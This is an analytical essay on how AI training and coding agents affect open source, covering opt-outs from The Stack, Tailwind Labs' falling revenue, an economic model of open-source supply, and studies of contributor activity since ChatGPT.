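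Opting out is also difficult for shared projects, because one decision covers many contributors who may disagree. In 2026 a contributor to NixOS, a version of the Linux operating system, started a forum thread called *Opt out of HuggingFace's "The Stack"*. The contributor objected to being in the dataset but had no authority to withdraw the organisation's repositories, which hold many people's work. Another member was happy for models to learn from the project, since they would then get better at helping its users. Someone put the matter on the agenda of the project's steering committee.

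### Why removal does not reach existing models

Deleting a file from the dataset doesn't change a model that has already learned from it. The only sure way to remove the file's influence from the weights is to retrain the model without it, and nobody retrains a large model for one developer. According to The Turing Way, people had downloaded The Stack 50,200 times by May 2023, when BigCode released StarCoder.

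The terms of use require people who download the dataset to keep their copies up to date, but old versions have still gone into new models. *EngGPT2* (2026), a report on a new language model, lists among its training data a collection drawn from version 1.2 of The Stack, for which BigCode had processed opt-out requests only up to 9 February 2023. A developer who opted out in March 2023 could therefore still have code in the training data of a model released three years later.

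One participant in the NixOS thread saw no point in opting out now, because every commercial coding agent had surely trained on the dataset already. The contributor who started the thread replied that opting out had no downside and might keep the code out of future models. That seems right, since companies often train new models and are likely to want recent code. But opting out can only affect future training, so it doesn't help someone who objects to the training that has already happened.

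### Opt-out against opt-in

For *What Makes Code Generation Ethically Sourced?*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) surveyed 32 people who build, study or use code-generation models, including six who had asked for their code to be removed from The Stack. Three of the six said that developers' code should be included only if they opt in. One wanted companies to train only on code that developers had volunteered, with no exception for MIT-licensed code "released as such before the proliferation of LLMs".

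This developer had two complaints. The first was that silence is not consent, since someone who hasn't objected may never have heard of the dataset. The second was about what people meant when they chose permissive licences. A programmer who put a date-handling routine under the MIT licence in 2012 probably expected other programmers to use it, and could hardly have imagined a company using it to train a product that might compete with them for work.

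The usual reply to the second complaint is that the licence sets no limit on purpose. The MIT licence lets anyone deal in the software "without restriction", and a NixOS member recalled learning, as a young free-software advocate, to imagine one's worst enemy using the code. This is hard to dispute as a reading of the licence. Unlimited permission is valuable because nobody has to ask the author again for each new use, and many earlier uses, such as cloud computing, would have surprised earlier developers too. But the reply doesn't apply to files that have no licence, and it doesn't remove the attribution condition. One person in the thread who was content with training still wanted companies to follow the licence terms. The reply also doesn't settle the separate moral question of whether a use the licence allows can still be wrong for lack of consent.

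Defenders of opt-out say that nobody can ask millions of authors for permission. Xu and colleagues sympathise with the developers but concede that opt-in is difficult when the data comes from millions of repositories whose owners may list no contact details. Even authors with a public address might not answer. For *Developer Perspectives on Licensing and Copyright Issues Arising from Generative AI*, Stalnaker, Wintersgill and colleagues (2024) invited developers at 30,659 public addresses to take a survey, and 574 took part, fewer than 2%. Agreeing to a request takes less effort than a 15-minute questionnaire, so the response rate might be several times higher, but most of the code would probably still be missing. Because most people leave defaults alone, the small number of opt-outs is also weak evidence that developers approve.

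GitHub could also ask each person who creates a repository for their preference and store the answer where data collectors can read it, which would avoid the need to email everyone. Xu and colleagues propose a consent-management system for open-source repositories. Until one exists, they suggest that objectors adopt licences that forbid AI training, although code under such a licence would no longer be open source in the usual sense, because open-source licences cannot prohibit particular uses. The exclusion of copyleft code from The Stack is some evidence that a preference attached to the code can work at scale, since BigCode left out that code without receiving a request from most of the developers who wrote it.

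European law uses a form of opt-out. Stalnaker and colleagues explain that the EU's AI Act requires companies that provide general-purpose models to identify when copyright holders have formally reserved their rights and to respect those reservations.

### What the surveyed practitioners wanted

Xu and colleagues first asked their 32 respondents to define ethically sourced code generation in their own words. Fifteen mentioned licensing or copyright, six mentioned consent, and three wanted payment for the people whose work was used as training data. When asked later what harm unethical sourcing could do, five people (15.6%) named the exploitation of open-source developers, and one wrote that developers were not getting "the recognition or compensation they deserve". Three expected damage to open-source communities, such as projects closing their code to avoid data collection. The researchers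 had not offered these answers as options, but respondents had already rated a list of ethical concerns that included labour rights, which may have brought exploitation to mind.

When asked whether any existing model was ethically sourced, 22 people (68.8%) said none was, seven said some were in part, and two said yes. One of those two had opted out of The Stack and praised OLMo 2, an open model, for not using data without consent. Xu and colleagues point out that OLMo 2 was trained partly on The Stack. Most developers are unlikely to know where the dataset has been used if even someone who had opted out of it did not.

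The respondents ranked accuracy as the most important thing to preserve. Five would accept no loss of accuracy in exchange for ethical sourcing, and nine would accept a loss of up to 10%. Xu and colleagues take this to mean that most people find accuracy loss unacceptable, but these 14 are fewer than half of the sample. The 2022 model trained only on permissively licensed code solved about a fifth fewer problems than the model trained on everything, a bigger loss than those 14 would accept.

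These percentages are weak evidence about open-source developers in general, and the survey is more useful for identifying objections than for measuring how common they are. Twenty-one of the 32 respondents were researchers and only five were software developers. Many of the people invited had written papers on language models and ethics, and they probably worry about the subject more than most programmers do. The six who had left The Stack came from a separate round of 50 invitations, which had a 12% response rate, compared with 3.3% in earlier rounds. Even if the 32 respondents had been a random sample, five people giving the same answer would be consistent with a true share of anywhere from about 7% to 32%.

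Stalnaker and colleagues' survey is much larger, with 574 respondents, and leans the other way. They recruited people who had followed or contributed to AI coding projects on GitHub, which they acknowledge may over-represent frequent users of the tools. They asked about attribution, payment and training without permission. Opinions varied widely on who should own generated code or be compensated for it, and respondents tended to see using AI-written code as similar to reusing any existing code. Neither survey shows whether most open-source developers feel exploited or content.

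### GitHub's new terms and what other companies disclose

Commercial practice has also moved towards opt-out. In March 2026 GitHub announced that from 24 April it would, by default, train AI models on users' interactions with its Copilot assistant. HackerNoon, a technology site, reported that this includes code from private repositories and that users can opt out. Readers who answered its poll were divided on how to respond.

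GitHub can't reasonably argue that asking is impracticable here, because Copilot users sign in and the company could show each of them a yes-or-no question before collecting anything. It presumably chose opt-out because that would include far more people. The new terms also cover only what Copilot users type and receive, so they don't help people whose published code has already been used to train a model.

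Developers who want to keep their code out of other companies' models must first find out whether it is there, which is difficult. Lozhkov and colleagues noted in 2024 that OpenAI and Google had disclosed almost nothing about how they built GPT-4 and Gemini, and that Meta, Mistral and DeepSeek had published the weights of some of their models but not the training data. Little had changed by August 2026. That month, the lawyer Pamela Chestek wrote on a mailing list of the Open Source Initiative, which approves open-source licences, that every line of open-source code is probably in every large language model. Smith (2026), in *For Approval*, replied that more than 100 American lawsuits over AI training were under way and that the public still knew little about what the companies were disclosing in them.

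Smaller AI developers are hardly more open. Only 7.1% of the models on Hugging Face declare their training data in the standard description fields, according to *Don't Trust the Label* (2026). Others may describe it elsewhere, but a programmer would have to read each model's documentation to find out. Unusually, anyone can search The Stack, so programmers who find their code there at least know which dataset to ask about. *Fresh Data for Coding Models* reports that companies including Nvidia and JetBrains have trained models on earlier versions of it.

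## Tailwind CSS: more users, less income, and an economic model of why

Licences and opt-outs concern copying, but an open-source project can also lose income when people use its code exactly as the licence allows. This happened to Tailwind Labs, a small Canadian company that maintains Tailwind CSS, a free toolkit for designing web pages. In January 2026 its founder, Adam Wathan, said that revenue had fallen nearly 80% even though the toolkit was more popular than ever, and he blamed AI.

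Later that month, Koren and colleagues published an economic model in which AI reduces rewards for open-source developers generally, and many of them stop sharing code. They used Tailwind as an illustration, so the company's troubles are not an independent test of the model.

### How the documentation sold the templates

CSS is the language that sets the colours, spacing and layout of a web page. Tailwind gives developers a large set of short class names, such as "text-center", to attach to parts of a page, so they rarely have to write CSS themselves. Few people remember all the names, so developers used to look them up on Tailwind's documentation site. *Tailwind finds “stable, long-term home” with Shopify acquisition* (Scott, 2026) cites a 2025 survey in which 51% of respondents used Tailwind, more than any other toolkit of its kind.

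The toolkit is free under the MIT licence. The company earned its money by selling website templates and ready-made page components for a one-time payment of $300 to $400. It advertised them on the documentation site, which Wathan called "the only way people find out about our commercial products" in a GitHub comment that the programmer Simon Willison (2026) reproduced on his blog.

This worked well while the toolkit was spreading, because new users had to consult the documentation and some then bought templates. In a 2026 interview on the podcast Startups for the Rest of Us, *What happens when AI starts competing with your open source business?*, Wathan recalled that revenue peaked in early 2023. At its height, the company made millions of dollars a year. It employed up to eight people and tried to pay them more than they would earn elsewhere.

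### The layoffs and the rejected file

On 18 November 2025, a developer opened a pull request to add a version of Tailwind's documentation that language models could read easily. On 6 January 2026, the company laid off three of its four engineers, according to PPC Land's *Tailwind CSS lays off 75% of engineering team as AI impacts revenue*. Wathan closed the pull request the next day, explaining that traffic to the documentation had fallen by about 40% since early 2023, and revenue by close to 80%. "Making it easier for LLMs to read our docs just means less traffic", he wrote in a comment quoted by the security company Socket.

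The file would have helped people who use Tailwind through an AI tool, and it would have taken little work to add. Wathan refused it because the company earned money only when people came to the site. Before AI, improving the documentation had helped both users and sales, but an improvement aimed at AI tools would now have lost the company customers.

The decline had been slow enough to overlook. Wathan told the interviewer, Rob Walling, that each month he had assumed revenue had stopped falling. When he plotted the figures in late 2025, he found that monthly revenue was dropping by about $15,000 every month and that within six or seven months the company would be unable to pay its staff. He chose to lay people off while the company could still afford generous severance pay.

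### How much of the fall was due to AI

Lost traffic alone can't explain the fall in revenue. If spending per visitor had stayed the same, a 40% drop in traffic would have cut revenue by 40%. An 80% drop means that revenue per visitor also fell, by about two-thirds. Walling put the fall in revenue at about 70%, which would still mean each visitor brought in half as much as before.

AI could have caused this second loss too. Someone who can ask a model to design a pricing page has less reason to pay for a template, and Wathan described AI as the company's competitor from the moment it appeared. This problem is separate from losing visitors, since a project that sells support contracts or hosting might lose just as many visitors even if a model couldn't produce what it sells.

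But on Startups for the Rest of Us, Wathan also gave reasons unrelated to AI. By 2023 most web developers had heard of Tailwind, and a business that sells to each customer once needs a steady supply of new customers. Rival products had also multiplied, including free ones. ChatGPT came out at the end of November 2022, just before revenue peaked, so a gradual decline from early 2023 fits the spread of AI and a saturated market equally well.

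Walling suggested that the company should have charged a subscription. Wathan mostly disagreed, saying that fewer customers would have bought, and that those who did could have subscribed for a month, downloaded every template and cancelled. He also expected Tailwind to go out of fashion, as developer tools tend to, and had wanted to collect the profits while it was popular. He conceded that annual subscriptions for teams might have made a substantial difference. Subscriptions would at least have kept some revenue coming from companies that already used the toolkit, though those companies might have cancelled once AI could do the work.

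Wathan said AI is "a big part of the story" but not necessarily all of it. That seems fair, and the published figures are too limited for a more exact answer. For that, an outsider would need separate sales figures for new and existing users, or the accounts of a similar company whose customers had not started using AI.

The growth in use is also hard to interpret, because Tailwind's figure of 110 million installations a week includes every download of the package, even automatic ones when a company rebuilds its website. Coding agents add further downloads. Installations can therefore grow much faster than the number of people who might buy a template.

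### Sponsors, then a buyer

Wathan had also talked about the layoffs on his podcast. The episode spread far beyond his usual audience, and companies began offering to sponsor the project, which had previously struggled to find sponsors. Scott reported that several of these companies were AI companies. By the time of the interview with Walling, sponsorship alone covered all the company's expenses, which were much lower after the layoffs.

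On 9 September 2026 Tailwind announced that Shopify, a large Canadian e-commerce company, was acquiring it. The companies did not disclose the price. Wathan (2026), in *Tailwind Labs is joining Shopify*, promised that the toolkit would keep its MIT licence and that his team would continue to maintain it. Tailwind stopped accepting new customers for its templates and for ui.sh, a newer product, but existing customers kept their access.

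The free code therefore outlasted the business that had paid for it. Shopify was an early user of Tailwind and relies on it for its own products, so it has a reason to fund maintenance even if nobody visits the documentation. Firms in Carter and Woodward's survey already paid for most open-source work in a similar way, through the wages of their own employees. For this to happen, a project needs to be important to a large firm, and somebody there needs to know it. Tailwind had both advantages, as well as a founder whose bad news reached a wide audience. A volunteer who maintains a small package that other software uses only indirectly is unlikely to have any of the three.

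### A model of who shares code

The model in the January 2026 paper by Koren and colleagues is adapted from trade models in which firms pay to develop a product before they know how good it is, and only those with better products go on to sell abroad. In the paper's version, a developer puts resources into writing a program before knowing how good it will be. Most programs turn out close to the minimum quality, and a few are much better.

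Once the program exists, the developer decides whether to share it as an open-source package. Sharing has a fixed cost, τ, which covers packaging, documentation and maintenance. Each user picks one package, and each user brings its maintainer a reward, π, such as money, reputation or a job offer. The developer shares a program of quality q only if

π × n(q) ≥ τ,

where n(q) is the number of users that a program of that quality attracts.

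AI enters through v, the share of use that goes through an AI tool. Koren and colleagues first assume that only direct users bring a reward, because only they read the documentation, report bugs or notice that the maintainer sells something. The average reward per user is then

π = π₀ × (1 − v),

where π₀ is the reward when everybody uses packages directly.

Suppose users bring maintainers a total of $10 million a year, and sharing a package costs $5,000 a year. With the paper's parameters, the average shared package earns $10,000, twice the cost of sharing it, because a few excellent packages attract far more users than the weakest one. The $10 million therefore supports 1,000 packages. If 70% of use moves to AI tools, the total reward drops to $3 million, which supports only 300.

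Even before AI, developers in this model start too few projects because they consider only their own reward, which is much smaller than the value users receive. Koren and colleagues put development costs at about 0.1% of the value users get. Anything that reduces developers' reward moves supply further below the level that would be best for everyone.

### Cheaper development and lost engagement

AI also makes packages easier to use and combine, which helps developers as well as other users. The model represents this as a multiplier on the usefulness of every package,

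u = (1 − v)^(−1/θ),

where θ measures how readily people switch between using a package directly and using it through AI. At v = 0.7 and θ = 3, the multiplier is 1.49. Existing software is one of two inputs to new software, the other being human labour, and with a software share of one-third the improvement cuts the cost of development by about 12%.

Koren and colleagues first consider this effect alone, in what they call the short run. Developers use AI to write software, but users still deal with projects directly and maintainers keep their full reward. The number of projects that developers start (entry) then rises by about 16%. The average quality of shared packages rises by about 5%, and so does user welfare, the value that users expect from the available packages.

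The number of shared packages does not change, because users still bring the same total reward and sharing still costs the same. The extra projects compete for the same users, so a program has to be better to be worth sharing, and more programs stay private. Koren and colleagues see a parallel in the AI-written code that people upload to public repositories but nobody else uses.

In the long run, users also switch to AI tools, and the reward per user falls. Easier development still encourages people to start projects, but the smaller reward discourages them more. In the model, a 1% fall in reward per user reduces entry by 1.25%, while a 1% rise in the usefulness of packages increases entry by less than 0.4%.

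### The numbers at 70% AI use

The paper's main example uses four parameters besides v.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| β | share of existing software in making new software | 1/3 | studies of technology firms |
| γ | how rare very good programs are (higher means rarer) | 3 | distribution of GitHub stars |
| σ | how easily one package replaces another | 1.5 | a study of video games |
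| θ | how easily AI use replaces direct use | 3 | experiments with AI coding assistants |

When only direct users bring a reward, the number of shared packages is multiplied by 1 − v. At v = 0.7, the number falls by 70%.

Entry changes by the factor (1 − v)^k, where

k = 1 + β(1/σ − 1/θ) / (1 − β/γ) = 1 + (1/9)/(8/9) = 1.125.

Since 0.3^1.125 is about 0.26, developers start about 74% fewer projects. This drop is a little larger than the drop in the reward because developers build new software out of existing packages. Having fewer packages makes every new project harder, which further reduces the number started. AI alone would have cut the cost of development by 12%, but with fewer packages, developing software costs about 16% more than it did before AI.

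Average quality falls by only about 5%. Developers start 74% fewer projects but share only 70% fewer, so they share a slightly larger proportion of what they write, including some weaker programs. According to the paper's introduction, the minimum quality for sharing rises in the long run, but the paper's formulas imply that it falls slightly.

User welfare combines the average quality of packages, their usefulness and their variety:

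0.95 × 1.49 × 0.3^(1/1.5) ≈ 0.64.

Users are therefore about 36% worse off, despite having better tools. Almost all of the loss comes from reduced variety. With 70% fewer packages, users are less likely to find one that suits their task. In the model, this reduces welfare by 55%, and the gain from AI offsets part of that loss.

### How much reward would be enough

Koren and colleagues then ask how far the reward per user could fall without reducing entry. Cheaper development compensates for some loss of reward, so the reward does not have to stay at its old level. The smallest reward that keeps entry unchanged, as a fraction of the old one, is (1 − v)^ω, where

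ω = (1/θ) / (1/β + 1/σ − 1/γ) = (1/3)/(10/3) = 0.1.

At v = 0.7 this comes to 0.89, so the reward could fall by only about 11%. If 30% of users are direct and bring in the full reward, each AI-mediated user would have to bring in about 84% as much as a direct user, since 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.84 ≈ 0.89. Alternatively, AI-mediated users could bring in nothing if at least 84% of maintainers' rewards came from sources that don't depend on how people use the code, such as grants. Koren and colleagues conclude that an open-source ecosystem that relies entirely on direct engagement "cannot survive widespread AI adoption".

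The 84% threshold applies only to entry. The paper's threshold for quality is much lower and depends on the ratio σ/θ, here one-half. If AI-mediated users bring in at least half as much as direct users, average quality doesn't fall at any level of AI use. At v = 0.7, the threshold is even lower by the paper's equations, about 35%.

That 35% is also enough to prevent any loss of user welfare. Koren and colleagues don't report this result, but it follows from their equations and makes their conclusion much less alarming. If AI-mediated users brought in 84% as much as direct users, entry would be unchanged and users would be about 44% better off than before AI.

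| Case | Reward per user | Shared packages | Entry | Average quality | User welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short run: AI helps developers, users still engage directly | 0% | 0% | +16% | +5% | +5% |
| 70% AI use, which brings in nothing | −70% | −70% | −74% | −5% | −36% |
| 70% AI use, which brings in 35% as much as direct use | −45% | −45% | −45% | 0% | 0% |
| 70% AI use, which brings in 84% as much as direct use | −11% | −11% | 0% | +4% | +44% |

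The relevant requirement depends on the aim. The 84% requirement matters to people who want as many open-source projects as before. Users mainly need good software that suits their task, and by that measure AI-mediated users could contribute much less before anyone was worse off. This might not reassure maintainers, since 45% fewer people would be starting projects.

### Does the reward depend on engagement?

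The 36% loss occurs only if maintainers lose the entire reward from a user who switches to AI. That is nearly true for a company that sold templates through its documentation, but much less accurate for open source as a whole. A maintainer's reputation rests partly on download counts, which rise when agents install packages. Employees paid to work on the Linux kernel earn the same wage whether or not anyone reads the documentation. Contributors can also learn and have fun with few or no users, and those motivations ranked highest in a survey by Gerosa and colleagues.

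Koren and colleagues allow for rewards of this kind in their more general formula but doubt they are large enough. They cite a market estimate that large enterprises accounted for more than 69% of spending on open-source services in 2022. That is below the required 84%, and it covers only one kind of reward. But if 69% of all rewards were independent of how people use code, and AI-mediated users contributed nothing to the rest, then at v = 0.7 entry would fall by about 14% and users would be about 31% better off. The predicted collapse therefore depends heavily on a share that nobody has measured.

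The value of v is uncertain too. Koren and colleagues chose 70% as an example. They cite an estimate that AI wrote about 29% of Python functions by American contributors at the end of 2024, and Anthropic's 2025 statement that its model wrote 70% to 90% of the company's code. Both figures describe how much code AI writes. A developer who accepts code from an agent may still look up how a package works, report a bug in it or recommend it to a colleague, so the share of use that brings the maintainer nothing could be much lower.

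### Is human labour still essential?

In the model, AI saves developers effort only by making existing packages easier to use. Designing and writing a program still takes people as much work as before. Koren and colleagues justify this assumption with a 2025 study in which experienced developers used agents but kept control of design and the most important code.

This assumption is already dated. The 26% to 56% productivity gains behind θ come from experiments with early coding assistants, and coding agents now do far more of the work. If AI also cut the human work in a new program to about a sixth of what it was, entry and user welfare in the model would return to their old levels. Developers would still share 70% fewer packages, because that number depends only on the reward and the cost of sharing, but the packages would be better.

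The model holds the cost of sharing constant, even though that cost includes documentation and maintenance, which AI can help with. If it fell by 70%, as much as the reward, developers would share as many packages as before and user welfare would not change. But AI can also raise this cost, since somebody has to read the bug reports that people generate with it.

Neither change would restore the income of a company like Tailwind Labs. When the work takes less effort, a smaller reward can be enough to justify doing it, but a maintainer who depends on that reward for a living still earns less.

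### The borrowed parameters

No one has estimated how easily one open-source package replaces another. Koren and colleagues took their σ of 1.5 from a study of how the variety of video games affected US demand for consoles between 1994 and 2002. They think software packages are harder to replace than games, in which case 1.5 is too high and losing variety would harm users more. With σ at 1.2, for example, user welfare would fall by about half instead of 36%.

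User welfare falls only if people switch between direct use and AI more easily than between packages (θ > σ). This is plausible, because a package does the same job however it is used. But the paper infers θ from how much AI raised productivity at a given level of adoption, and larger gains would imply a lower θ. In the model, 70% AI use makes each package about 1.5 times as useful. If the true figure were above 2.2, users would gain overall even with 70% of packages gone.

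The distribution of quality matters much less. Koren and colleagues based γ on the most popular GitHub repositories, where star counts fall off about twice as steeply as they do across all repositories. Using the figure for all repositories would raise the loss in user welfare only from 36% to about 40%.

### No measured fall in supply

Koren and colleagues document rising use and falling engagement. Tailwind's downloads rose while questions about it declined on Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer one another's questions. But Stack Overflow was losing questions on almost every subject, so the decline is weak evidence about Tailwind in particular. The paper does not measure a fall in the number or quality of shared packages.

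Uploads to public repositories were still rising. Koren and colleagues consider this consistent with their short-run result, in which people start more projects but the number of worthwhile packages they share doesn't rise. That is reasonable, but it makes the model hard to check by counting repositories. A better test would be to count the packages that other projects depend on and check how many still have an active maintainer.

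The model compares two settled states and has no timeline, so a 70% fall in packages isn't a forecast for any particular year. It also leaves out existing code. When a maintainer gives up on a package, people can keep using it under its licence, but security flaws go unfixed and it gradually stops working with newer software. If supply does shrink, abandoned packages may be an earlier sign of it than packages that never get written.

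The model's division between a short run and a long run fits some projects better than others. In the short run, developers adopt AI while the users of packages still engage with them directly. But Tailwind's users are developers, so the first people to adopt AI were the ones whose visits had funded the toolkit. A package that hobbyists or office workers use directly might have had a few years before visits fell.

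Package use seems to be growing as AI spreads, which matches the model's assumption. In a 2026 survey described in Slashdot's *How Will AI Affect Open Source Development?* (2026), 60% of software teams said AI coding assistants had increased the number of outside packages in their code.

### What commercial open-source companies report

Most companies built on open-source software report a better experience than Tailwind's. The Linux Foundation's *The State of Commercial Open Source 2026* (November 2026) surveyed 225 founders and enterprise leaders. Of these, 72% said AI had been a net benefit to their company, and 8% said it had done net harm.

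The gains so far are mostly in the companies' own work: 73% mentioned higher productivity, 46% a larger market and 39% new ways to make money. Most companies had not changed their strategy because of AI. Among those that had changed how open their main product was, nearly twice as many had opened more of it as had closed it. This is some evidence that the supply of shared code from companies is not shrinking.

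These results are compatible with the model's short run, in which AI makes development cheaper and rewards do not fall. They also fit what the companies sell. According to Slashdot, 63% earn money from support and services, 49% from managed cloud hosting and 43% from "open core", where the basic product is free and some features cost extra. About two-thirds combine at least two of these. A company that hosts a database for its customers gets paid for running it, whether a person or an agent chose it, so AI-mediated users may bring in nearly as much revenue as direct users do. Tailwind Labs, by contrast, depended on one-time sales of something that a model could imitate, and it found its customers through web pages that they no longer needed to read.

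The sample probably skews the results toward optimism. The invitation to the Linux Foundation's *2026 COSS Survey* (2026) asked for founders and enterprise leaders and offered a discount on the foundation's courses. People whose companies had already failed were unlikely to answer, and founders tend to be optimistic about their own businesses. The venture capital firm Serena co-produced the study, whose sponsors included Amazon's cloud division and Red Hat, which both sell services based on open-source software. Respondents also judged AI's effect overall, so a company could report a net benefit from faster programming while losing some of its customers.

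More importantly, the survey covers companies with something to sell. Matthieu Lavergne, a partner at Serena who co-wrote the study, expects agents to become open source's largest users and thinks founders should set prices for them. A hosting company can charge agents because they need an account to run anything there. A volunteer who publishes a package under the MIT licence on a free registry has no similar opportunity to charge. Koren and colleagues suggest that AI companies share subscription revenue with these maintainers, based on which packages the companies' agents use.

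## What contributors have done since ChatGPT: the measurements

Researchers have compared what open-source contributors did before and after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Koren and colleagues' model predicts that developers will share fewer packages if AI tools deprive them of their rewards. So far, people are publishing more code than before, and the growth has sped up since coding agents became common in 2025. It is much less clear whether more people are volunteering or newcomers are staying.

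### What the studies count

Suppose 100 people sent a project 200 pull requests in 2021, and 80 people sent it 400 in 2025. The project received twice as many proposed changes from a fifth fewer contributors. Suppose also that 30 of the 2021 contributors were newcomers and 12 of them came back the next year, while 40 of the 2025 contributors were newcomers and only 4 of them came back. The project attracted more newcomers but kept fewer of them. None of these numbers shows whether people are sharing more new projects of their own.

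Most studies count commits, pull requests and repositories, because GitHub records them automatically. Volunteers are harder to count, since GitHub has no reliable record of whether an employer pays for somebody's work, and one person may have several accounts. Coding agents make the counts harder to interpret, because one person with an agent can produce as many commits as several people used to.

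### How fast AI use spread

Early on, few developers said openly that they used AI. Xiao, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Admitted GenAI Usage in Open-Source Software*, searched 14,785 established projects, sampled in February 2024, for notes in which developers said they had used ChatGPT or Copilot. They found such notes in 156 projects, about 1%. Actual use was probably far higher, since developers don't have to leave a note.

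Daniotti and three co-authors (2026) tried to detect AI-written code directly. They collected Python functions (short blocks of code that each do one job) written by people, mostly in 2018, before capable models existed. One language model described each function in English, and another wrote a new function from the description. The researchers trained a program to tell the two versions apart, then ran it on 5 million functions from 2019 to 2024. They estimated that by the end of 2024, AI wrote about 29% of the Python functions that American developers contributed to open-source projects. The share was 23% to 24% in Germany and France and 20% in India.

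Those figures are now out of date. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) reports that by early 2026 a single agent, Anthropic's Claude Code, had written or signed more than 5% of all new commits to public repositories. *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests* (Rojas, 2026) reports that agents drafted more than 40% of new pull requests on GitHub in September 2026, up from 17% in March. GitHub can count only the agents it detects, so the true share is probably higher. *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (EconoTimes, 2026) points out that GitHub's activity totals generally include private repositories, so the share in open source alone may be different.

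### The amount of code

In spring 2023, people in Italy lost access to ChatGPT for four weeks after the country's data protection authority intervened. *Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) used the ban as a natural experiment, tracking 88,022 GitHub users in Italy, France and Portugal from eight weeks before the ban until four weeks after it ended. If Italian developers changed their behaviour and the others didn't, the ban was probably the reason.

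When the Italians lost ChatGPT, their combined number of new repositories, commits and pull requests fell by 6.4% relative to the other two countries. Their use of programming languages new to them fell by 8.4%. When ChatGPT came back, they wrote 9.6% more reviews, bug reports and discussion posts. This increase is a little surprising, because one might expect people with a chatbot to talk to each other less.

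By contrast, an earlier study of the same ban (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024) found no significant overall change in output between the four days before it and the four days after. Less experienced developers even did better without ChatGPT. Bonabi and colleagues reply that four days is too short, because programmers design, write and test software over weeks. That is reasonable, but a longer window also leaves more time for other events in Italy to affect output, and there are only two comparison countries. Some Italians could also have reached ChatGPT through a foreign connection, though Bonabi and colleagues tested for this and concluded that it made little difference.

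The ban also can't show whether the critics' main worry is justified. It removed access to ChatGPT for a month, but it didn't change how companies trained their models or give maintainers any reason to feel better rewarded, so a developer who had stopped sharing code in protest would have had no reason to start again in April 2023. The study therefore measures how much ChatGPT helped with the work.

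Daniotti's team followed individual developers for longer and compared each person's output at different levels of AI use. Moving from no AI use to the American average, with AI writing 29% of functions, was associated with a 3.6% rise in commits per quarter. An earlier draft, *Who is using AI to code?* (Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues, 2025), put the rise at 2.4%, so the estimate depends a good deal on the data and methods. Errors in detecting AI code probably make both figures too low. Even so, the rise in commits is small relative to AI's share of functions, which suggests that AI mostly wrote code that people would otherwise have written themselves.

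The studies differ on who gained. In the published version of the study by Daniotti's team, the whole increase came from experienced developers, whose commits rose by 6.2%. Developers new to GitHub used AI the most, for 37% of their code, but showed no significant gain. In Italy, the developers whose output depended on ChatGPT were mainly novices. The difference might come from the tools, the measures or the definition of a novice, but neither study shows which.

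Newer tools have had much larger effects. Demirer and colleagues studied more than 100,000 GitHub developers, partly using Microsoft's internal data on who used which tool. They matched each person who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from exactly a year earlier, when fewer people had such tools. The table shows the increases 21 to 30 weeks after adoption. The last row is the sum of the effects of autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer and agents that finish a task alone.

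| Tool | Lines of code | Commits | Pull requests | Repositories worked on | Releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autocomplete | +228% | +36% | +11% | +14% | +10% |
| Agents working alongside the developer | +741% | +109% | +65% | +26% | +20% |
| All tools together | about +1,630% | +180% | about +150% | +50% | +30% |

The increase shrinks at almost every step from writing code to releasing it. Demirer and colleagues explain this by the work that people still do at each step, such as reviewing a change or deciding that a version is ready. In their model, human effort and the output of the previous step are poor substitutes. If people put in the same effort as before, the parameters they fitted imply

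y = (0.75 × x^(−3) + 0.25)^(−1/3),

where x is the growth in output at one step and y is the growth at the next, both as multiples of the old level. Autocomplete multiplied lines of code by 3.28, which gives y = 1.54, close to the 51% rise they measured in the number of files changed. However large x becomes, y can't exceed 0.25^(−1/3), or about 1.59. More code alone can therefore raise the next step's output by at most 59%. Agents can get past this limit because they also do some of the later work, such as opening pull requests.

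People may adopt a tool just as they begin a busy period, which would exaggerate its measured effect. To address this, Demirer and colleagues chose comparison developers who had also just opened a pull request. They also ran the same test on two tools without AI and found much smaller effects. The figures for releases are less reliable than the others because most developers had published no release before adopting the tool and had to be left out. None of the figures measures code quality.

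Activity across GitHub has grown too. GitHub's annual report, *Octoverse* (2026), announced record numbers of commits and pushes (uploads of commits to the site). Rojas reports 2.5 billion contributions to public open-source projects in the year to September 2026, more than double the previous year's total.

Agents don't seem to account for all of this growth. They opened 110 million pull requests in September, about six times as many as in March. These counts and the agents' shares of all pull requests imply that pull requests with no detected agent also rose, from roughly 90 million in March to between 134 and 165 million in September, assuming the agents' share in September was between 40% and 45%. Some of these probably came from agents that GitHub failed to detect, and many were in companies' private repositories. Still, the figures don't show people as a whole withdrawing from the platform.

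### New projects

The best evidence of a decline comes from Lefrere, Poinsignon and colleagues' preliminary working paper, *Generative AI and the division of labor in Knowledge Work* (March 2026). They drew a random sample of a million GitHub accounts, removed organisations and nearly inactive users, and were left with about 47,000 developers. They counted how many public repositories each developer was active in every month from 2021 until about the start of 2025. After ChatGPT's release, the average fell both for independent developers and for those linked to a firm or other organisation.

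To compare the two groups, they estimated

Y = β × (Post × Inst) + α + γ + ε,

where Y is a developer's outcome in a given month, such as the number of active public repositories. Post is 1 from November 2022 onwards and 0 before, and Inst is 1 for developers linked to an organisation. The term α captures lasting differences between developers, γ captures anything that affected everybody in a particular month, and ε is what remains unexplained. The coefficient β was about −0.06, meaning that organisation-linked developers reduced their public repositories by about 6% more than independent ones did. These developers were active in 2.87 public repositories on average, so the extra cut comes to about one repository for every six of them. The gap kept widening and reached about 10% after twenty months.

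The regression cannot show whether ChatGPT reduced sharing overall, because γ absorbs any change common to both groups. If everyone had cut their repositories by half, β would be zero. The evidence for a general fall is a graph of monthly averages, and many things could have lowered them. People often lose interest in an account as it gets older. Technology companies also laid off many staff in late 2022 and 2023, which might explain why organisation-linked developers cut back more.

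The grouping is also rough. Lefrere and colleagues counted developers as organisation-linked if they listed an employer or had contributed to any repository owned by an organisation. Volunteer projects often keep their code under an organisation's account, as NixOS does, so a volunteer who once fixed a bug in such a project would count as organisation-linked. The 6% gap is therefore a poor measure of the difference between paid and unpaid developers.

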